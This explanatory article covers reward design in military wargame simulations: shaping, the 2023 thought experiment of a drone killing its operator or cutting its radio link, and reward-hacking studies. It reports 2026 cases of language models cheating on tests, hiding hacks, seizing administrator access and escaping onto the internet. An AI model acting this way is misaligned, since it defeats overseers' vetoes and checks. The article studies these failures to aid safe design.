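# Reward design and reliability in AI-enabled wargames and combat simulations

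## How learning agents are used in simulated war

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which the players' decisions shape what happens next. Armed forces use wargames to teach officers, test plans and work out what forces they need. Historically, the players have mostly been people, but military laboratories now also train computer programs to take their places or to control the tanks and aircraft that players command. Many of these programs learn by reinforcement learning. The program tries actions, receives a number for the results, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn higher numbers. The formula that produces the number is called the reward function. It usually represents what the designers want imperfectly, and the size of the mismatch affects what anyone can learn about war from the simulation.

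### Human games, combat simulations and artificial players

*Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD's Wargaming Efforts* (2023), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, distinguishes wargames from military exercises and from modelling and simulation. Exercises move real troops and equipment, whereas wargames focus on how people make decisions, without moving real forces. Modelling and simulation produce mostly quantitative results. A model represents a system in physical, mathematical or logical form, and a simulation runs the model through time. A combat simulation is software that computes movement, detection, fire and losses from the orders given to simulated forces.

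Wargames and combat simulations are often used together. A professional wargame usually has a blue cell for friendly forces and a red cell for the enemy, as Defense News explained in *Marine wargames offer a look at the future and fuel dissent* (2024). It often also has a white cell that adjudicates the players' moves, meaning it decides their outcomes. A combat simulation can do part of the white cell's work.

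Experts disagree about whether a game without people is still a wargame. Black and Darken (2024), in *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making*, found no definition that the whole field shares. The US military's joint planning manual requires that "people make decisions". Peter Perla, who wrote *The Art of Wargaming*, held that the active and central involvement of human beings distinguishes wargames from other models (quoted in *Wargaming Lessons from Exercise Sea Dragon*, War on the Rocks). A contributor to Marine Corps University's *Forging Wargamers* goes further and calls wargames without people pointless, because a computer's pass or fail verdict on a plan is of little use to a commander who cannot follow how the computer reached it. This objection is strongest when a sponsor sees only a score, and weaker when someone replays the games and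 studies them. A looser usage, which the study of artificial players needs, counts a program as a player if its decisions change the course of the game.

Such players can control anything from one unit to every side in a game. An agent, the program that chooses the actions, may control a single tank or aircraft; the military calls a simulated unit under software control a computer-generated force. An agent may also command a whole side against people, or agents may play every side. Atlatl, a deliberately simple combat simulation from the US Naval Postgraduate School, is played on a board of hexagons ("hexes") and allows both of these last arrangements. In a second paper, *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming* (2024), Black and Darken describe a browser window in which a person can play against an agent, and a mode without any display in which agents fight each other.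 In the second mode, Atlatl can play a thousand games for one comparison. Large human wargames, by contrast, take months to prepare, and a Navy logistics game that GAO's auditors watched in May 2022 had more than 200 participants.

The skills an agent needs depend on its purpose. In training, it serves as an opponent. China's People's Liberation Army, which acknowledges its lack of recent combat experience, has turned to computer wargames partly to fill that gap, according to Black and Darken, and its Mozi system is used both to educate officers and to build agents. A classroom opponent has to be plausible and instructive, but some unrealism does little harm if an instructor is there to point it out.

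Testing tactics and comparing plans require running a simulation many times. At the US Army Research Laboratory, Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues adapted the planning simulator OpSim for learning agents, as described in *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021). OpSim runs much faster than real time. It can replicate one brigade mission 30 times, which would take 240 hours in real time, and rank friendly plans by casualties, equipment losses, ammunition and fuel. NATO is at an earlier stage. Its Joint Warfare Centre held its first AI-enabled wargame experiment on 28 November 2025 to find out whether teams of people and AI are workable in training and planning, according to the centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025).

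The most demanding use is to inform government policy. US defence organisations use wargames, alongside other analysis, to develop war plans and operating concepts and to decide what types of forces they need. GAO notes that a game's sponsor may use the results at its discretion. The Marine Corps has said that its preparations for the next war are based partly on wargame results, despite objections from critics interviewed by Defense News. Expectations of the technology are also rising. The Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory's *Wargaming Division* page calls for simulation and AI to make wargaming more realistic, scalable and "predictive". But Black and Darken, who are building learning agents for wargames, write that wargames are neither predictive nor complete replications of reality. These statements are hard to reconcile, and which one is right matters to anyone deciding how far to trust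 a result.

### How an agent learns from reward

Reinforcement learning runs in a loop. At each step the agent receives a description of the situation, the state *s*, and picks an action *a*, such as moving one hex north or firing. The simulation then returns a number, the reward *r*, and a new state *s'*. The agent's rule for turning states into actions is called its policy, which has nothing to do with government policy. The rule usually gives each possible action a probability. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a more general case, in which the agent gets only an observation of the world and has to keep its own running estimate of the rest. Assuming that the observation reveals everything is a simplification. It doesn't hold in a combat simulation with fog of war, where each side sees only what its sensors detect.

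The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the total of all rewards from now to the end of the game, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward one hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its full value, and with γ = 0.9 it counts for almost nothing. "Expected" means averaged over chance, since where simulated shells land and how the opponent moves vary from game to game. The discount factor can change how an agent fights. A review by Goecks and colleagues reports that Boron and Darken found, in small simulated engagements, that the choice of γ led agents towards different principles of war, including mass (the concentration of combat power).

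In a very small game, a computer could store the value of each action in each state in a table. Combat has too many states for this. Eight different units on a board of 100 hexes, one to a hex, can be arranged in about 7.5 quadrillion ways, not counting terrain or damage. Researchers therefore use deep neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers arranged in layers. The network takes in the state as a stack of map grids, such as one for friendly units, one for enemy units and one for terrain (a recent version of Atlatl has 17), and outputs a probability for each action. After a batch of games, the training algorithm changes the adjustable numbers slightly, so that actions with better returns than expected become more probable and actions with worse returns become less probable. Because similar positions produce similar outputs, the agent can act in positions it has never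 met, though its actions there may not be sensible.

Training a learning agent takes many simulated battles. Goecks and colleagues built a brigade attack, TigerClaw, inside the commercial video game StarCraft II and ran 12,800 battles a day on 35 processors. They still found this too slow, because their agents needed more than 40 million training steps, or about five days, to perform satisfactorily. In the simulator OpSim, they collected 212,000 battles in 44 hours. Nobody can gather this much experience from real forces, so the agent learns about war entirely from the simulation, including its errors.

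A learning agent also needs an opponent. A scripted opponent is easy to build, but the agent may learn only how to beat that script. In self-play, the opponent is a current or earlier copy of the agent, or of a rival that is also learning, so the opponent improves as the agent does. AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached the highest competitive level in StarCraft II, learned partly through self-play and partly by imitating hundreds of thousands of games by expert players. Self-play produces agents that play well under the simulation's rules, but it does not ensure that the opponent resembles a real army, because the training never requires either side to behave like one.

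### Sparse rewards, shaped rewards and a company that walks in circles

A reward given only for winning the battle reflects the designer's goal most accurately, but it is often the least helpful for training. An agent that starts by moving at random may play thousands of battles without ever earning this sparse reward, so the training algorithm has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, such as for closing with the enemy or gaining ground, a practice called reward shaping. It speeds up learning, but it can also teach the agent the wrong behavior.

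In a hypothetical wargame, a company starts 3 hexes from an objective worth 10 points. It moves one hex a turn, and the game ends when it takes the objective or after 40 turns. To encourage progress, the designer adds 1 point for every move that brings the company closer. Going straight to the objective takes three moves and earns 13 points. But the company can also step back one hex, which loses no points, and then step forward again, which earns 1. If it does this 18 times before advancing, it collects 18 extra points and still takes the objective on turn 39, for a total of 31. A competent learning algorithm will therefore learn to move back and forth before taking the objective.

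In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a learning agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which can be any estimate of how promising the state is. The bonus for a move from *s* to *s'* is then the discounted change in potential:

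F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Their theorem is that adding F to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, whatever potential the designer picks. The proof is short, and Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, goes through it line by line. Let Q(*s*, *a*) be the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and playing as well as possible from then on. It equals the immediate reward plus γ times the best Q available in the next state, averaged over chance:

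Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s', a') ]

Subtract Φ(*s*) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(*s'*) inside the brackets:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max ( Q(s', a') − Φ(s') ) ]

This is the same equation for a game with reward r + F and action values Q − Φ. Each action value in the shaped game is therefore the original value minus Φ(*s*). Since Φ(*s*) is the same for every action in a given state, the ranking of the actions does not change. The same identity holds for suboptimal policies, so a nearly optimal policy in the shaped game is also nearly optimal in the original.

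For the company, let Φ be minus the distance to the objective, and take γ = 1. A step forward now earns 1 point and a step back loses 1 point, so each loop earns nothing and both plans score 13. They tie because the original game gives a flat 10 points for reaching the objective at any time, and under the theorem the added reward doesn't change how plans rank, including ties. A designer who cares about speed has to build it into the original reward, for instance by setting γ slightly below 1.

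| Reward function | γ | Straight march | 18 loops, then the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for the objective only | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| plus 1 for each closer move | 1 | 13 | 31 |
| plus potential-based bonus | 1 | 13 | 13 |
| 10 for the objective only | 0.99 | 9.8 | 6.8 |
| plus 1 for each closer move | 0.99 | 12.8 | 24.0 |
| plus potential-based bonus | 0.99 | 12.8 | 9.8 |

With γ = 0.99, the naive bonus reverses the order of the two plans, while the potential-based bonus adds exactly 3 points to each and keeps the order. Ng and colleagues also showed the converse, that any other change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them all by a positive constant, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. With γ = 0.9, for example, the naive bonus does no damage here, because points from later loops are worth so little that the straight march wins by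 10.8 to 4.9. The bonus reverses the order once γ rises above about 0.96, so a designer could test a reward function at one setting, find nothing wrong, and have it fail at another. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse and colleagues, 2022) later characterised the full set of reward changes that preserve optimal policies. In games with several players, potential-based shaping also preserves the Nash equilibria, which are the combinations of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone.

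A time limit can make the bonus favor one failed plan over another. If the 40 turns run out while the company is one hex short, it has collected 2 points of bonus, but it would have collected none by staying where it started. Both outcomes are worth zero in the original game. The usual remedy is to treat any end of the game, including by timeout, as a final state with potential 0, so that every plan gains the same 3 points whether it succeeds or fails.

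Published military work mixes safe and unsafe forms of reward, often without comment. In TigerClaw, Goecks and colleagues gave the blue force 10 points for crossing a wadi (a dry riverbed) and deducted 10 for retreating back across it. This behaves like a difference in potential, so a force gains nothing by shuttling back and forth. Their OpSim reward deducts 0.01 points per kilometre from the goal at every step. That penalty is not a change in potential, so it can alter which plan is best. An agent that waits ten steps at 10 kilometres loses one point, the same as for the destruction of a friendly unit. It therefore has a reason to hurry into fire that a careful commander might wait out, though Goecks and colleagues do not report that their agent did so.

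The theorem protects only the original reward. If that reward already departs from the intended objective, which is called reward misspecification, shaping by potentials will preserve the mistake. Behaviour that earns high reward while failing the intended objective is known as reward hacking, and the circling cyclist is a mild case. Penalties are a common source of trouble because an agent will accept one in exchange for a larger reward. TigerClaw awards 10 points for each enemy unit destroyed and deducts 10 for each friendly unit lost, so giving up one unit to destroy two gains 10 points, regardless of who is in the lost unit. Goecks and colleagues acknowledge that their agents will sacrifice units for a higher final score, that a human commander might not accept this, and that balancing the penalty against the other goals is difficult. The same problem affects norms, the rules that forces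 are expected to keep, such as the law of war or rules of engagement. An agent has no reason to keep a norm that its reward function omits, and it will still break a norm backed by a penalty if the gain elsewhere is large enough. Designers who want a rule to hold without exception have to remove the forbidden action from the agent's options.

### What "reliable" can mean

People who call a simulation reliable may mean that it represents combat accurately, that its agents behave as the people they stand for would, or that the conclusion follows from the runs. Evidence for one of these claims does not support the others.

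TigerClaw illustrates the difficulty of representing combat. The team took weapon ranges from open sources and unit speeds from the scenario's operation order, but estimated how much damage units could inflict and withstand, aiming to keep the fight challenging for both sides. This is a sensible way to build a training environment for an algorithm, but it can't support claims about how many tanks a real brigade would lose. Learning agents make such weaknesses worse because they search for whatever increases their reward. In early experiments, the Army team's agent found and used a fault that let armoured vehicles cross impassable terrain. A tactic that works only because of an error or simplification in the software is called a simulator exploit. Goecks and colleagues warn that training often gives no sign of an exploit, and that people discover it only by looking closely at what the trained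 agent does. They also see agents that find such faults as a useful way to test the simulator.

Defence organisations approach this question through verification, validation and accreditation. Verification checks that the software does what its design says. Validation checks that it represents reality well enough for a stated use. Accreditation is a responsible authority's decision to approve it for that use. The tank on impassable ground could be a failure of verification, if the design forbade the crossing but the code allowed it, or of validation, if the design never mentioned it. The stated use matters a great deal because a simulation that is good enough for teaching lieutenants to read a map may be useless for choosing between two missiles. Official standards set out what validation for a stated use requires.

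It is harder to check whether agents behave like the people they stand for, and how much this matters depends on the purpose. Goecks and colleagues leave open how human-like their agents' strategies are and how human-like they need to be. An inhuman opponent may be an advantage for finding holes in a plan. Black and Darken cite the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that nobody, however rigorous, can list the things that would not occur to him, and they hope that agents with goals of their own will get past that limit. Inhuman behaviour is a defect, though, when the purpose is to forecast what a particular adversary would do. The usual check is face validity, the judgment of experts that the behaviour looks realistic, but this is weakest for wars that no expert has seen, where it would be most useful. Testing a model with human players is a firmer check. *Illustrating a Model-Game-Model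 Paradigm for Using Human Wargames in Analysis* (Davis, 2017) describes a RAND project that began with a model of crisis planning on the Korean peninsula and then tested it in a human game in Seoul. The game confirmed many aspects of the model but also exposed shortcomings, which led the project to add further options and considerations to the model.

The third question, whether a result holds beyond the conditions tested, would remain even with a perfect simulation and perfectly lifelike agents. In one experiment Black and Darken trained two Atlatl agents on a board of 10 by 10 hexes, one that saw the whole board and one that saw mainly its own surroundings, and compared them with a scripted agent over 1,000 games. The script averaged 814 points, the agent with the full view 1,096 and the agent with the local view 1,071. With standard deviations of 63 or less over that many games, chance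 is not a plausible explanation for the gaps. But training had used a single scenario with the same starting positions every time. The results therefore show that these two networks beat this script under these conditions, but not that learning agents beat scripts in general or that a full view of the board is better than a local one. More games of the same kind would only make the same finding more precise. Black and Darken say it remains to be seen whether the ability carries over to other starting conditions, and their next experiment used random ones. In the early training results from that experiment, the agent with the full view learned very slowly, while the agents with local views learned relatively quickly.

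## The 2023 story of a drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 a US Air Force colonel told a conference in London about a simulated drone that killed its operator to score more points. He withdrew the account within ten days because no such simulation had taken place. The story is still worth examining because it depends on a fault in a reward function, and simple arithmetic is enough to test whether that fault would produce the behaviour he described.

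### The talk and the correction

The speaker was Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, at the Royal Aeronautical Society's Future Combat Air and Space Capabilities Summit on 23 and 24 May. The fullest record of his talk is the Society's account, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, by Robinson and Bridgewater. Hamilton had worked on an automatic system that stops F-16 fighters from flying into the ground, and was then testing F-16s that fly themselves. He warned the audience not to rely too much on AI, which he said was easy to deceive and liable to produce unexpected strategies.

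Hamilton described a drone ordered to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator who had final approval over each strike. Training had rewarded the drone for destroying sites, so each refusal denied it points. "So what did it do? It killed the operator," Hamilton said. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders. The Society quoted Hamilton as saying "We were training it in simulation", which is hard to read as describing a hypothetical.

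The story gained wide attention on 1 June through the news sites Insider and Motherboard, according to *The Three Laws of Robotics Will Be Violated Like All Other Laws*, a commentary in the national-security newsletter Forever Wars. It lost detail as it spread. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators…* (2023) quotes a tweet, shared hundreds of times, that mentioned a simulation only in its attached screenshot.

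On 2 June the Society added a notice to its report, in which Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke", that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, "real or simulated". He added that nobody would need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. An Instagram video posted the same day still presented the simulation as fact. *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation…* (Tuquero, 2023), published by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, rated the claim false.

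The denial is probably true, though outsiders cannot confirm it. Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek said the service had conducted no such simulations. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator…* noted that a headquarters press office might not know about an obscure test at Eglin, the Florida base where Hamilton commanded the 96th Operations Group. But Hamilton would have known, and he denied it too. The Air Force's other explanations are weaker. Stefanek suggested that the press had taken Hamilton's comments out of context, and a spokesperson later complained to DefenseScoop of "inaccurate reporting" (*What the Pentagon can learn from the saga…*, 2023). If the Society quoted Hamilton correctly, the error was in what he said. Full Fact could not find out who devised the thought experiment or where.

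### A toy calculation

The reward function in the story counts all destroyed missile sites, whereas the intended objective counts only those the operator has approved. Suppose there are 10 sites worth 10 points each, the drone has time for 10 strikes, the operator vetoes three, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). Suppose also that a veto locks the drone's weapon for that site, but the drone can fire if the operator says nothing. Hamilton did not mention such a lock, but the story doesn't make sense without one, because the drone would otherwise ignore the operator and earn 100 points.

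A drone that obeys its operator's vetoes destroys seven sites and scores 70 points. If it first kills the operator, which takes as long as one strike, it receives no vetoes and destroys nine sites, for 90 points. A 50-point penalty for harming the operator reduces that score to 40, so obeying again scores higher. But the drone can also cut the radio link, which takes the same time, stops the vetoes and carries no penalty, so it scores 90.

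| Reward function | Obey | Kill the operator first | Cut the radio link first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for each site destroyed | 70 | 90 | 90 |
| the same, minus 50 for harming the operator | 70 | 40 | 90 |
| 10 for each site destroyed with explicit approval | 70 | 0 | 0 |

More generally, let the operator veto *k* sites worth *v* points each, and let interference cost the time of *c* strikes and a penalty of *P* points. Interference then pays whenever

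(k − c)v > P

In the example, the left side is 20, so a penalty of 50 is more than enough to protect the operator. With a stricter operator who issues seven vetoes, the penalty is too small, because obeying earns 30 and killing the operator earns 40 even after losing 50. A designer who relies on penalties has to set them for the strictest operator the drone might meet and think of every other way the drone could stop a veto.

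The rule in the last row of the table avoids both problems by scoring only explicitly approved strikes, so silence does not count as approval. A drone that begins by cutting the link earns nothing. If it destroys the seven approved sites first, cutting the link afterwards leaves its score at 70, so it has no incentive to cut it.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments by Jan Leike and colleagues, includes a more general version of the problem, in which a person may switch the agent off. If being switched off brings a return of zero, an agent benefits from preventing it when it expects a positive return and from causing it when it expects a negative one. The goal is an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption, which is hard to design. For example, the drone's designer could award 10 points for every veto obeyed. Obedience would then earn 100 points, and attacking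 the operator would not increase the score. But an obeyed veto takes no strike time, so a drone with time for only five strikes would gain by provoking more vetoes.

The sums also depend on assumptions that Hamilton did not state. The drone must be able to aim at the operator and the link, so a programmer must have put both on its list of possible targets. The simulation must include an operator who has a location, can die and then sends no more vetoes, and a tower whose destruction cuts the radio link. If the operator is a person at a keyboard, or a line of code that returns yes or no, simulated missiles cannot hit the operator. Finally, the agent must have tried these actions in training. An ordinary reinforcement learner has to fire at the operator by chance before the higher score can reinforce the behavior, because it does not infer that the operator is an obstacle.

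This last condition is easy to meet once the others hold. A drone that picks its first target at random from ten sites, the operator and the tower will hit the operator or the tower in one game out of six. The chance that it has tried neither after 20 games is below 3 per cent, and training usually takes thousands of games. The outcome therefore depends mostly on whether the team that builds the simulation makes the operator a possible target, lets the operator's death unlock the weapon and rewards the drone for every site destroyed.

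The War Zone asked why anyone would deduct points for attacking friendly forces when software could block the attack outright, for instance by geofencing, which limits where a vehicle may go or fire. In the BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test*, Steve Wright, a professor of aerospace engineering, said aircraft designers always include a second computer, programmed by older methods, that can shut off the first if it behaves strangely. Either safeguard could stop the attack on the operator regardless of the reward function. But a software block protects only the targets it lists, so one that covered the operator but not the tower would leave the same gap as the 50-point penalty.

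### Programs that did exploit their rules and rewards

Real programs have exploited badly chosen scores and rules for more than forty years, and one of the first well-known cases came from a wargame. In 1981 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered a tournament of Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron, in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a fixed budget and then fight with it. His program, Eurisko, had simulated thousands of battles, altering both the designs and the rules of thumb it used to alter them. Its fleet consisted mostly of slow, heavily armoured ships with many small weapons, quite unlike the other players' fleets, and it won. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to give more weight to a fleet's agility. Eurisko won again, partly because its fleet destroyed its own damaged ships to stop them slowing down the rest. Lenat stopped entering after the organisers threatened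 to end the tournament if he won a third time.

Eurisko did not use reinforcement learning. It had no policy trained on a reward, and Lenat regularly went through its output and threw out what looked useless. In a 1983 article he gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the first victory. The result was closer to a simulator exploit, as the designs worked because of the way Traveller's rules computed damage and agility. It was not reward hacking, since the fleets were legal and Lenat wanted to win. The exploit did no harm in a tournament, but a navy that used the same rules to decide which ships to buy would have learned very little about real ships.

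The boat-racing agent in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) is a plain case of reward hacking. CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the race and trained an agent to maximise it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each circle to their reappearance. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. Anyone who looked only at the score would have wrongly concluded that the agent raced very well. The shaping theorem does not prevent this failure, because the fault was in the original reward.

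Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents make such faults worse. They used four simulated environments: motorway traffic, a city's COVID-19 restrictions, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies. They wrote nine flawed reward functions and paired each with a "true" reward representing the intended objective. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others substituted one measure for another, or measured only part of the road. They trained agents on the flawed rewards, scored them on the true ones, and varied the size of the neural networks by factors of a hundred to ten thousand.

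In five of the nine pairs, the agents did worse on the true reward, and in four of those five the decline came suddenly as the networks grew. One traffic agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys for everyone but rewarded average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop their cars on the slip road so that traffic on the main road never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but left the passengers in the stopped cars stranded.

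A sudden change of this kind is a problem for anyone who has to approve an agent, because testing a smaller version may not reveal it. Checking that the flawed reward usually agrees with the true one does not help much either. In most of the cases Pan and colleagues examined, the two were strongly and positively correlated, but the agents still exploited the difference. They also tried automatic detectors that compare an agent's actions with those of a trusted agent. Every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, where guessing would score 50.

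The researchers wrote the flawed rewards themselves, so the rate of five failures out of nine does not carry over to other projects. Whether some cases count as failures also depends on the true reward they chose. The insulin agent counts as a failure because it reduced the patient's health risk at a higher cost, a trade-off many patients would accept. In Riverraid, the only environment with a combat theme, a reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible generally did no harm. However, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game ran on, which earned them a high reward for doing nothing.

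Results from 2026 complicate the link with capability. The leading AI systems are now language models, which developers train partly by reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks, such as software tests. The models often try to pass these checks by cheating. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, but that studies disagree about whether they cheat more often. Britain's AI Security Institute also found no clear trend. In its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model examined on cybersecurity tasks sometimes tried to cheat. Designers should therefore test for the pattern in Pan and colleagues' experiments, without assuming that it will appear or that it won't.

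Some recent incidents resemble the drone story more closely than the boat race does. One of AISI's tasks had no solution because of a configuration error. The model under test tried to get into the institute's evaluation systems by writing code and running it on an outside internet service, which set off a security alert. Rogero also reports that OpenAI's models, during training, exploited an internal software system for over two months, first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI revoked the access, patched the holes and continued training. Days later the models had found a new way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on their tests. No operator with a veto was involved, but as in Hamilton's story, the trainers closed one route and the models took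 another.

Penalties and instructions have had mixed success against this behaviour. If developers penalise a model for written reasoning that mentions a hack, the model may learn to keep hacking without mentioning it. In a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, a model hacked its task in 80 per cent of runs, and adding "Please do not cheat" to the instructions did not change that rate.

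The toy calculation assumes that the drone has to find the radio tower by chance, as a drone trained from scratch would. A language model already has general knowledge of radios and chains of command, so it may try an action that it never practised in that setting. It is unclear how much of this is improvisation. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave coding models unfamiliar problems in an environment from which the answers could not leak. Nearly every model searched for the answers anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in earlier training environments that did leak answers, and that it is not a sign of intelligence.

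Cheating can also make a test result nearly meaningless. METR tried to estimate the longest software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests…*, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. A wargame score from an agent that exploits its simulator would be open to the same doubt.

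### What follows from a thought experiment

Hamilton's story does not describe an observed event, so it cannot show how often trained agents attack their operators, or that the Air Force ever built one that would. It offers only an argument about how such behavior could arise. If a reward function rewards every target destroyed, and silence from the operator counts as permission, a competent learner that can silence the operator has an incentive to do so. Designers can check for this before any training by working out how much reward the agent would receive if the operator stopped answering.

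The experts who commented on the story in 2023 drew different conclusions. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that he did not think it could have happened as described, and that the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons would have caught the problem. Paul Scharre, who helped to write Pentagon policy on such weapons, was also sceptical, but for a reason that fits the toy calculation better. He said that learning agents often do surprising things, but rarely because they understand their situation and turn on their controllers, and more often because they take directions literally or find a hack in the reward. He gave the example of a program that learned to pause Tetris just before it lost. The incidents of 2026 make his claim about agents turning on their controllers less secure for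 language models, but it still holds for agents like the drone in the story.

Forever Wars argued that the Air Force's denial missed the point, because a "human in the loop" is no real safeguard if the machine can remove the human. That is true if the human can only object, but not if the system needs explicit approval before each strike, the software enforces that rule, and the agent cannot forge the approval. Killing the operator would then leave the agent unable to strike. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official, drew the opposite lesson, saying that the thought experiment should increase confidence in the department's ability to develop AI safely. It is weak evidence for that too, because by Hamilton's own account the idea came from outside the military and nobody tested anything.

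Even if the simulation had taken place, Hamilton's conference account would have established little, because it gave no way to tell whether the drone had learned its behaviour or followed a planned scenario. The BBC reported that some people suggested at the time that a planned scenario was more likely. Telling the two apart would require the reward function, the list of actions available to the drone, the rule for a lost radio link, and a record of how the drone's behaviour changed during training.

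## Three reward functions for simulated fighter opponents

Fighter pilots practise in simulators against computer-generated forces, which usually follow fixed scripts. Toubman's doctoral thesis at Leiden University, *Calculated Moves* (2020), studied whether a learning program could produce such opponents and how much the results depended on its reward function. Unlike Hamilton, Toubman published the details of his reward experiment, so readers can work out which behaviour the rewards encouraged and check his explanations against the results.

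### Learning by reweighting written rules

In the experiment, two red fighters learn to shoot down one blue fighter that follows a script. They learn through dynamic scripting, not a neural network. *Adaptive game AI with dynamic scripting* (Spronck, Ponsen and colleagues, 2006) proposed this method for computer games, as a way for computer-controlled opponents to adapt to human players.

An expert first writes a stock of rules. One rule might be that a fighter on patrol starts attacking when its radar detects an enemy. Every rule has a weight, and before each fight the program draws a set of rules at random, favouring those with larger weights. These rules are the fighter's policy for that fight. Afterwards the program adjusts the weights of the rules that contributed. If *R* is the reward, which runs from 0 to 1, the adjustment is

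change in weight = max(100 × (R − 0.5), −25)

A reward of 1 adds 50, and a reward of 0.5 changes nothing. A reward of 0 would subtract 50, but Toubman capped the loss at 25 so that a few unlucky defeats would not put a usually good rule out of use.

Dynamic scripting can learn from about a hundred fights, because the rules already contain most of the tactics. It also produces a policy that an instructor can read. However, the agent can only combine existing rules in new ways, so it cannot invent a manoeuvre that the rules don't include.

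The fights take place in LWACS, a simulator from the Netherlands Aerospace Centre whose fidelity Toubman calls relatively low. Aircraft move on a flat plane without gravity or air resistance. Each has a radar, a receiver that warns of enemy radar, and four missiles. A fight ends when a missile destroys any aircraft or after ten minutes, and a timeout counts as a defeat for red. Norms play little role, because every aircraft belongs to one of two teams and the software lets a fighter shoot only at the other team.

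### The three formulas

The simplest reward gives the red team 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. It exactly matches the goal of winning, but Toubman considered it sparse and noisy ("unstable" in his term). Because the reward is sparse, a team that keeps losing never learns which defeats were close. The noise comes from chance. A well-judged missile shot sometimes misses and a poor one sometimes hits, so the program may weaken good rules and strengthen bad ones.

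To deal with the sparseness, Toubman designed a reward function that combines winning, missiles used and time. Let *m* be the number of missiles the red team fires, out of the eight it starts with, and *t* the length of the fight in minutes.

If red loses: R = ⅛ × m/8 + ⅛ × t/10

If red wins: R = ¾ + ⅛ × max(0, 1 − m/7) + ⅛ × (1 − t/10)

The reasoning is that a losing team came closer to winning if it survived a long time and took many shots, and that a winning team did better if it won quickly with few missiles. The 7 in the second formula allows for the one missile that every victory needs.

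Toubman's third reward function addresses the noise. It scores each missile by its probability of kill, the chance that it destroys its target once it arrives, and ignores whether it actually does. The simulator lets the fight continue after every arrival as if the missile had failed. If the missiles arrive with kill probabilities *p₁*, *p₂*, *p₃* and so on, their scores are

r₁ = p₁

r₂ = p₂ × (1 − r₁)

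r₃ = p₃ × (1 − r₁ − r₂)

and the red team's reward is the sum of the scores of its own missiles. In the thesis's example, the first missile has a kill probability of 0.1 and earns 0.1. That leaves 0.9 to be earned, so a second missile with a kill probability of 0.8 earns 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The two scores add up to 0.82. If the missiles succeed or fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so 0.82 is also the chance that at least one of them kills.

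Blue's missiles reduce what is left in the same way. If a blue missile with a kill probability of 0.5 arrives first and red's 0.8 missile second, red earns 0.4, the chance that blue's missile fails and red's succeeds. In general, red's reward is the probability that red makes the first kill, given which missiles arrived and in what order. The agent is still learning to win, but the reward replaces each missile's random outcome with its expected value. Toubman describes this slightly differently, writing that the reward removes winning and losing from the learning process.

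### Win rates

Toubman tested each reward function in four scenarios. In the basic one, blue attacks and never evades. In the second, blue holds its fire until it is close, and in the third it evades missiles. In the fourth, blue switches between the behaviours from the other three scenarios, keeping each one for as long as it beats red. Each of the 12 combinations of reward function and scenario had 150 separate runs. A run lasted 100 fights, or 150 in the two scenarios where win rates were still rising. The thesis gives a total of 75,000 fights, but that is the number for each reward function, and the total for all three is 225,000. The table shows red's win rate at the end of training.

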